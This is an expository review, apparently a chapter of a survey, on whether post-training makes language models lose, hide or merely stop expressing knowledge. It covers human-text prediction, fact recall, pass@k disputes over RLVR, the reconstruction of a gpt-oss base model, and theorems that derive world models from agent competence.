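*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted a particular user's next comment in 1,024 Reddit discussions. The base models received each discussion as plain text, and the post-trained models also received an instruction to simulate that user. The table shows each model's perplexity on the real comments and on comments it wrote itself.

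| Model | Real comments, base | Real comments, post-trained | Own comments, base | Own comments, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

The instruction did not close the gap in any of the models, but the size of the gap varied widely. Perplexity on real comments rose by a quarter in Mistral Small and more than sixfold in Qwen3, a reasoning model. Format may explain part of the increase in Qwen3, because the model normally reasons before it replies and a human comment begins without any reasoning. On messages that people had sent to chatbots, Qwen3's perplexity rose only from 3.8 to 6.4.

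Prompt format can even reverse the result. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity on user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chats. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.3 and its instruction-tuned version 26.2. Kang and colleagues got 4.3 for the similar Llama 3.1 8B base model on later messages from the same collection, using a plain transcript that ended in "User:". Opening messages are harder to predict, but most of this difference probably comes from the prompt. A base model predicts badly when the prompt is unlike its training documents, and a comparison that ignores this can make post-training seem to improve prediction.

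Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They correlated the probabilities that each model gave to the options (such as "accept" and "reject") with the actual choices. Across 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. To control for format, they also compared the models when both saw plain text and when both saw the chat format, and in each case the base model still won about five times as often as it lost. When the models were asked to predict what a human would do, the base models were ahead by 105 to 3.

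The post-trained models were better in simpler situations. They won 57 to 14 on games played once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 after that. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should behave and how they do. Post-training favours conduct that raters approve of, which is a fair guide to how people play a single textbook game, but people who have played several rounds against the same opponent bluff and retaliate.

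They conclude that post-training preserves the relevant knowledge and changes only which behaviour the model expresses, since general damage would have made the model worse everywhere. The reversal is evidence against general damage, but post-training could still have removed knowledge of how people behave in long games while leaving knowledge of short ones intact. None of the ten prompt wordings they could evaluate restored the missing predictions, and they did not try probes or retraining.

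Post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people's responses in most psychology experiments, but the effect seems to be growing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants. Post-training made the actual responses less likely under the model in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap, because it wouldn't change the model's top choice, and post-training also made that choice less accurate. Adding the participant's age, education and other details to the prompt made almost no difference.

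As far as these prompts can show, the missing predictions are not just unexpressed. Whether they are hidden or lost depends on what it takes to restore them.

### Retraining on human text

To test whether further training could restore the post-trained models' ability to predict text, Li and colleagues trained both the base and the post-trained models on text from each of their nine collections and measured perplexity again. The post-trained models still did worse. They conclude only that recovery is not trivial, and their experiment supports no more than that. It gives one result per model instead of results at several amounts of training, so the gap might have closed with more training. The base models also improved on the new text, so the post-trained models had to improve by more than the original gap to catch up.

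Naous and colleagues trained for much longer. They wanted a model that writes like a user, so they trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B to predict the user's messages in 343,951 WildChat conversations. These conversations yielded over a million training examples, and training took 227 hours on four GPUs. They tried starting from both the base model and the instruction-tuned one, and the version that started from the base model had lower perplexity on PRISM, a separate set of conversations.

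A gap that lasts after that much training makes real loss more plausible but doesn't prove it. In the artificial-grammar experiments described earlier, a network could take longer to recover a suppressed rule than a new network took to learn it. Post-training may similarly leave the weights at a poor starting point for this kind of learning without erasing the knowledge they held.

Better evidence of hidden knowledge comes from an experiment with another purpose. *Order Independence With Finetuning* trains Llama 2 7B and its chat version to answer questions in a way that does not depend on the order of the material, and checks their perplexity on Wikipedia articles as a precaution. We can express any recovery as a share of the original gap in log loss:

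share recovered = (L_chat − L_retrained) / (L_chat − L_base)

| Training data | Base, before | Base, after | Chat, before | Chat, after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-independent format | 12.66 | 12.76 | 17.04 | 15.36 | 35% |
| Ordinary format | 12.66 | 12.81 | 17.03 | 15.85 | 24% |

The base model got slightly worse, so the training evidently taught nothing useful about Wikipedia prose. But the chat model improved, so it must have kept some ability to predict such prose that its post-training had suppressed. At least two thirds of the gap remained, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the ability was lost or would have needed more training to recover.

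Another approach is to average the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models. The merged weights are (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_instruct, where λ is the instruction-tuned model's share. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), intermediate mixtures of Gemma 3 models regained calibration and diversity, and did better than a linear interpolation between the two original models' results would predict. Merging is useful to anyone who has both sets of weights, but it provides little evidence about what the instruction-tuned model retains, because at λ = 0 the merged model is the base model, regardless of what post-training destroyed.

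Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* that removing a single direction from the activations can also undo much of the assistant's writing style in most models. They measured style with AI-text detectors and did not test prediction.

### Turning gpt-oss back into a base model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, in August 2025 without its base version. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a modified copy that continues text like a base model. According to VentureBeat (2025), he had first tried and failed to get this behaviour with prompts. He then reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a very small change should bring it out.

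Morris used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. A 3,000 × 3,000 matrix has 9 million entries, for example, but at rank 16 the two thin matrices have only 96,000 in total. According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he applied LoRA to parts of three layers, which gave 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. The training data came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 16 samples, with at most 8,192 tokens in each sample, so it used fewer than 200 million tokens.

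The resulting model produces text like that found on the web. Given "What is the capital of France?", it adds more quiz questions. Given the opening of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it recites the first three lines, gets the end of the fourth wrong and then makes up its own lines. In short tests, Morris found that it could reproduce passages from three of six books. It is unlikely to have learned these passages from about 20,000 web pages, so they had probably stayed in the weights throughout.

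This fits the definition of hidden knowledge, since prompts had failed and a small change to the weights worked. It is much less clear how much of the original predictor came back. Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because that requires the base model. The model card gives samples but no perplexities. A reader could hardly tell from a few samples whether a model's perplexity was 12.7 or 17, which are the perplexities of Llama 2 7B and its chat version on Wikipedia.

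The training also made the model's output more like FineWeb, which may differ from the model's original training data. VentureBeat mentions critics who suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss largely on synthetic data. If they are right, the original base model's text may have been rather different from ordinary web pages, in which case imitating the web more closely would make the reconstruction less accurate.

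The same procedure would be far more informative on a model with a public base version, such as Qwen3 14B. Researchers could measure how much of the gap the procedure closes on text unlike FineWeb, and apply the same update to the base model as a control. Morris said he planned to work on Qwen's instruction-tuned models next.

### Does acting have to make prediction worse?

Li and colleagues suspect that no training method can avoid the loss entirely. A model that writes a long answer, or pursues any goal over many steps, must be able to rely on what it will do later. A base model draws each token from everything that might plausibly follow, and one bad token can ruin the rest. If each token has a 0.1% chance of doing so, a 500-token answer goes wrong 39% of the time. A model that behaves less randomly makes fewer such errors and can plan ahead, because it can predict its own next steps.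 But to predict human documents, a model has to keep all the uncertainty in them. Li and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off in any network of fixed capacity, even if better training methods make it milder.

Li and colleagues found that post-trained models continuing their own text gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models gave it well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. They also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of a post-trained model's answers. Its answers to a prompt shared fixed phrases in a fixed order, with most of the variety between those phrases. The base model's answers had no such shared structure, even when sampling settings made the overall variety of phrases similar.

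Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B and its post-trained version to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The post-trained model's activations contained more information about its own future text than the base model's activations contained about the base model's text. The base model's activations also predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's activations predicted the base model's text. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that the post-trained model has kept only a subset of what the base model knows. But the post-trained model's text is easier for any model to predict, so the second comparison reflects differences between the texts as much as differences between the models. Probing both models on the same human text would be fairer.

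A model can reasonably be highly confident on its own text, because it determines what comes next. The trade-off would be unavoidable only if the network had to treat human text in the same way, but on human text the post-trained models gave a non-negligible probability (more than 10⁻⁸) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. The narrowing is therefore largely confined to the model's own text, so some other change must account for its worse predictions of human text.

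In the 70/30 example, prediction and reward can conflict if the same context is used for both predicting and answering, because prediction requires a probability of 70% on the more likely option and reward requires 100%. Using a different marker for each task removes the conflict. The log loss then depends on the outputs after one marker and the reward on the outputs after the other, so a large enough network could do as well as possible on both. Li and colleagues object that prompts almost never specify the desired behaviour fully. That is true of ordinary prompts, but chat models are already trained with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and a marker for documents would be no harder to add.

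The two tasks still have to share a limited number of weights, and an update for one can disturb the other, as Tomihari's finding about similar activations for different texts suggests. Training on both tasks at once could limit this disturbance. A later section discusses the corresponding idea for agents, training on observations as well as actions.

Morris's model is a rough example of one network with both modes. It continues web text without the chat format and can still do reasoning tasks with it, though somewhat less well. Nobody has measured how good either mode is compared with a separate model. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the loss of predictive ability after post-training varied between models and was small for Mistral Small. On conversations in which people make bookings and ask for information, post-training raised Mistral Small's perplexity by only 4%, from 4.9 to 5.1,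 while it raised Qwen3 14B's from 5.0 to 72.

Li and colleagues also suggest using two models, one to act and one to predict. Kang and colleagues built a similar system, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. On the booking conversations, this system produced sequences of requests, answers and greetings that were closer to those of real people than either kind of model produced alone. But the candidates had to come from a base model. With Qwen3 14B choosing among Reddit comments written by its base version, the similarity to real comments was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity fell to 0.73 when Qwen3 14B also wrote the candidates.

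## Do the facts and the unused solutions survive?

Post-training often makes language models worse at predicting human text, but reinforcement learning on factual questions has improved their recall of facts.

### Recall of facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also came up in training, so the training could not supply the answers. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

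| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 22.9% | 34.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over models and question sets. It also raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%.

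To find out where the answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among the questions that the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those where the right answer made up at least half of the samples, about 52% where it appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% where it never appeared. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the facts that training later made their top answers.

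Repeated sampling found most of these facts without any change to the weights, so they were already in the model before training but usually went unexpressed. The facts that never appeared in 128 samples could have been hidden, but many were probably rare, since an answer with a 0.5% chance per sample is missing from 128 samples about half the time.

Training only on questions whose correct answers had never appeared in the 128 samples gave about 83% of the full gain, although these questions made up only about 18% of the training data. Some of the answers appeared during training, and the algorithm then reinforced them. There was no such gain on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only 4–5% of questions correctly. All three models had already been post-trained, and the comparison includes no base versions, so part of the improvement may have come from undoing damage from earlier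 stages.

Some facts are easier to recall in steps. In one medical coding system, 57.95 stands for the replacement of a urinary catheter. A model that cannot recall this directly may get there by first recalling the chapter and then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, and its instruction-tuned counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. When prompted to work down through the hierarchy of codes, they scored 79.2% and 71.7%. The gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, so about two thirds of it came from knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 had but did not express.

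Zhang and colleagues point out that released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so they ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on facts that were absent from large text collections, then tested it on facts that were common in those collections. Before training, the model had failed to recall any of these facts in three attempts each. The training and test facts covered different kinds of relation. Recall on the test facts rose from 0% to 10.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.0% after SFT on the same training data.

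The training data did not contain the test facts, so the recovered facts had not been lost. It is less clear whether they were hidden or only unexpressed, because three attempts are too few to rule out that the model would have produced them with more sampling.

The two studies differ on why reinforcement learning works better than SFT. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, repeatedly sampling answers from the model and training it on the correct ones. This method reached 9.6%, almost as high as GRPO, compared with 2.4% after a single round. Yang and colleagues found that a similar repeated method did clearly worse than GRPO (27.0% against 34.1% for Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions), and conclude that penalties for wrong answers matter too. In both studies, training on fresh samples from the current model helped.

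### Facts that go missing

Better average recall can hide forgetting. If a model forgets 100 facts and starts to recall 100 others, its accuracy stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers to individual questions from 12 multiple-choice sets. It does this for nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after further training. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the further training and incorrectly after it.

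Some answers change only because the model guessed. For a test with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

where a is accuracy. The first factor estimates how many questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, the result is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which they subtract from the observed forgetting.

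This correction is probably too small. Under its own assumptions, a model with 70% accuracy answers 60% of questions from knowledge and guesses on the other 40%. If it still guesses on those 40% after training, 0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by chance. The formula removes less than half of that because it treats the guessed questions as no harder than the rest. The reported forgetting may therefore be too high.

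Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above that. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason caused little forgetting in most categories, but moderate forgetting in general knowledge and high forgetting in culture. It also brought large gains in math and logic. Larger models tended to forget less. The study groups SFT and reinforcement learning together, and several of its reasoning models were trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so these results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

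A wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the fact is gone, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to have forgotten a great deal in many categories, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random multilingual text. The counts are compatible with the facts being lost, hidden or unexpressed. Cultural knowledge may be the most likely to have been lost, since a reward for solving math problems hardly depends on it. To establish that, researchers would need to try other prompts, probes and retraining on the missing answers.

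### Why training on a model's own samples can protect old behaviour

There is a theoretical reason to expect less forgetting from reinforcement learning than from SFT. Suppose a model gives old responses with probability w and new responses with probability 1 − w, and the two sets don't overlap. If SFT uses only examples of new responses, the choice between the sets adds −ln(1 − w) to the loss. This is 1.61 nats at w = 0.8, 0.11 at w = 0.1, and zero only at w = 0. SFT therefore removes the old responses even though no example shows that they are wrong. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the same happens when the two sets overlap.

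SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the training data to the model, which is an average over the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to the optimal policy, which is an average over the model's own samples. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, so it still contains old responses that receive as much reward as the new ones. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, minimizing the divergence from model to policy preserves the probability of the old mode (a separate cluster of responses) and distorts that mode only to the extent that it overlaps with the new one.

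This may seem surprising, because minimizing the divergence in this direction is often said to concentrate probability on a single mode. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested both directions on simple bell-shaped distributions. When the initial policy had only one mode, SFT could forget less than reinforcement learning. When it had several, which is probably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning forgot less, since it can move one mode towards the new task and leave the others where they are.

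The theory gives less reason to expect rare solutions to the training problems to survive, because real algorithms draw only a few samples per problem, and these often include no rare solutions. It also doesn't imply that SFT always erases old behaviour, since SFT preserves whatever behaviour its examples include.

### Can the base model solve more problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute about unused solutions. It compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128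 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the final answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the result there. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, which means that it was already likely to write them. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and does not add new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

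These results show that the trained model no longer produces some solutions in practice, but they don't show whether those solutions survive in the model. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's closed only a little of the gap between the two models, so more random sampling alone was not enough to recover most of the missing solutions.

Later in 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL project tested much longer training. The company's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in math, programming, science, logic and instruction following, using some 16,000 GPU hours. A small KL penalty kept training stable, and the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one so that the penalty would not hold the model near its starting point. According to the survey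 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL extended what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, some of whom work at NVIDIA) compared the ProRL models with their starting model question by question, using thousands of samples for most questions. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts. But if the two models were equally capable, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not easily explain the imbalance.

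The gains were real on certain puzzles. The first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested on three types of task, including one version of graph colouring. On another version, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every problem when it had 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

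*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a clearer case of expansion. A vision-language model solved none of the harder mazes in 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. Common math tests leave less room to show expansion. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) notes that many open base models solve nearly all the problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts, so it collects 181 problems that at least one of the tested models could not solve.

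### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

More recent work finds that, in the same training run, a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses usually outweigh the gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

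They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of math problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number were no longer solved, so the total can fall even when the model finds new solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

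Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found the same tension in an experiment where they controlled all the training. They taught a small network to recognize handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced pass@k. On the rare digits, it raised pass@k at first, but the network gradually forgot the common digits and pass@k fell again. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier findings, because a model has little to forget on unfamiliar tasks, so its gains are visible there, while in math its losses on easier problems can outweigh its gains.

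Researchers still disagree about whether the range of problems a model can solve expands early or late in training. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) instead reports possible narrowing at first, followed by expansion under prolonged training.

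Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can do. If complete solutions already appear among its samples, training makes them more common. If the model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If the skills are missing, the model probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some versions had mastered every component skill but did not improve, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of supervised examples of the combination made reinforcement learning effective.

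Neither of the strong claims from 2025 has held up well. RLVR can add solutions that the starting model did not produce in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Among rarely solved problems, however, standard runs on familiar math tend to lose more than they gain. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. It also doesn't show whether the missing solutions are still in the weights, since pass@k measures only what a model produces.

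### Solutions that the model no longer starts

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) looked for the missing solutions in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appears in a model's samples. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 puzzles.

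| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 22.8% | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.337 |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 0.111 |

Coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275. It did not fall below the base model's, but fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so its low coverage is weak evidence about which solutions it contained. Coverage also fell on puzzles the model could still solve, dropping from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 puzzles solved at both steps.

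Most of the change happened at the start of a solution. Zhou and Li took valid solutions from the program and measured how likely the model was to write them at steps 25 and 275. Up to the first arithmetic operator, the log probability fell by 4.50 nats per token, so each token became about 90 times less likely on average. In the rest of the solution, it fell by only 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3.

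They then supplied the opening, which was just the first number and operator, such as "4 ×". The model at step 275 completed a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose its own. Supplying the opening narrows the search, but choosing randomly among the remaining paths would succeed only about 7% of the time. The model at step 50 had succeeded 11.3% of the time with supplied openings, so training had improved its ability to finish solutions that it now rarely started. For 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time and the earlier one 47.5%.

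The model still had these solutions but did not express them, since adding a few opening tokens to the input brought them out without any change to the weights. But the user has to know which opening to supply. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125, and suppressing the written reasoning in Olmo 3 also did not restore variety in math.

The evidence is weaker for the 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 but could not solve at step 275 even with 2,048 samples. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into the model's failed attempts, it found a valid solution 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when choosing a path at random. At least some of these solutions had survived, though the experiment cannot show that all had.

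Zhou and Li also mixed the weights of the later layers with those from step 50. Coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, a relative gain of 37%, without lowering accuracy. This recovered only about 18% of the drop from 0.337, though the comparison is rough because the mixing test used fewer samples and puzzles. The result fits the idea that some solutions were hidden, but it is weak evidence because the added weights came from a checkpoint that still produced those solutions. Merging a base and an instruction-tuned model has the same limitation.

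Results on longer problems are similar. Zhou and Li collected opening calculations that a base model had used but its RLVR-trained version had dropped. When they supplied these calculations to the trained version, it reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on grade-school problems and 71.3% of the time on competition problems.

A different training method can also avoid much of the narrowing. In a separate Countdown experiment by Zhou and Li, a model trained with SFT on several listed solutions to each puzzle had a coverage of 0.709 at 33.3% accuracy, while a model trained with GRPO had a coverage of 0.268 at 42.9% accuracy. Raising the number of solutions shown per puzzle from one to eight increased the SFT model's coverage from 0.471 to 0.766.

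## What do the theorems that derive a world model from competence prove?

The experiments described so far looked in trained models for knowledge that their outputs no longer showed. Several theorems instead prove that an agent with certain abilities must have a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They do not prove that the agent can predict text.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This result bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because an agent can always consult the world itself.

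The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, which gives a single action a probability of 100% in every situation. Such a policy has zero entropy, like a language model after complete entropy collapse. If the theorem is right, an agent can act without randomness and still know probabilities precisely.

### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, written P below. The agent sees the current state exactly, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

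A simple goal specifies acceptable states or actions and a time (now, the next step or eventually). Simple goals can form a chain, which the agent must achieve in order, and "or" can join several chains. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest chain.

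A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

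|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any n above 1.

### Reading a probability from a series of choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup in 70% of attempts. We want to find this 70% from the robot's choices alone.

We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then pick up the cup at most r times in ten trials, or press the right button and then pick it up more than r times. The robot has to make all ten attempts either way, and it cannot influence how they turn out. Its best strategy is therefore to choose the likelier alternative, and the button it presses shows which one it chose. We then repeat the test with a different r.

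| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 95% | Right |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |
| 9 | 97% | 3% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at r = 7, the median number of successes. It would switch earlier if P were below about 0.645, because "at most six" would already be the better choice, and later if P were above about 0.742, because "more than seven" would still be better. A switch at r = 7 therefore means that P is between those two values. With 100 trials, the switch comes at r = 70 and means that P is between about 0.694 and 0.704.

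None of these choices shows any uncertainty. At r = 6 the robot always presses the right-hand button, even though it will then fail 35% of the time. A single row of this table shows only which side of one threshold the probability is on, as does the answer to the 70/30 question from the earlier section. The whole table gives much more information about the probability because the threshold changes from row to row.

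The procedure needs only the robot's first action, so we don't have to watch it pick anything up. But we need to know that the robot is competent. A robot that switched buttons at r = 7 out of habit would give the same answers, but they would not be evidence of a world model.

### How accurate the model has to be

The number of trials is smaller than the depth of the goal. Pressing the button is one step, and each trial adds two more (going to the cup and gripping it, then getting the required outcome). Ten trials therefore make a goal of depth 21, and N trials make one of depth 2N + 1. In terms of trials, the bound becomes √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). For P = 0.7 it gives these maximum errors:

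| Trials | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The much narrower ranges for the optimal robot show that these figures are conservative. Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n for small δ and large n.

A positive failure rate makes the switch a less precise guide to P because it lets the agent choose the worse alternative when the two are close. With δ = 0.5, the robot may commit to any alternative with at least half the chance of the better one. It can then press either button at r = 6 and r = 7, so the switch may come at 6, 7 or 8. If we see it at 7, we know only that P is between about 0.58 and 0.80.

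Longer goals make up for this. In 1,000 trials, the number of successes is almost always between 650 and 750, so a robot that committed to "at most 650" would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. That rate is too low even for δ = 0.9. For any δ below 1 and any desired accuracy, sufficiently long goals therefore require a model that accurate.

The theorem guarantees less about rare events. With ten trials, the optimal choices are the same for every P below about 6.7%, because zero successes is then more likely than one or more. The extracted model would therefore give the same estimate for an outcome that happens 5% of the time as for one that never happens. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited depth or a positive failure rate may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

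### Goals that end after one step

An agent that is good only at immediate goals need not have such a model. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal whenever the goal is to reach one of a set of target states at the next step. This agent has to know only which action makes the target most likely. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so an optimal policy does not narrow down any single probability. If the actions differ, the agent's choices show which one is more likely to reach the target, but not how likely.

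Multi-step goals avoid this problem because counting successes over many trials supplies a scale of thresholds. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that the scale can also come from outside the environment. He first considers an agent that bets on whether an event will happen and wins if it is right. Even if the agent bets perfectly on every possible event, its bets cannot in general distinguish a probability of 60% from one of 90%, since it makes the same bet in both cases. He then supplies a scale by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds.

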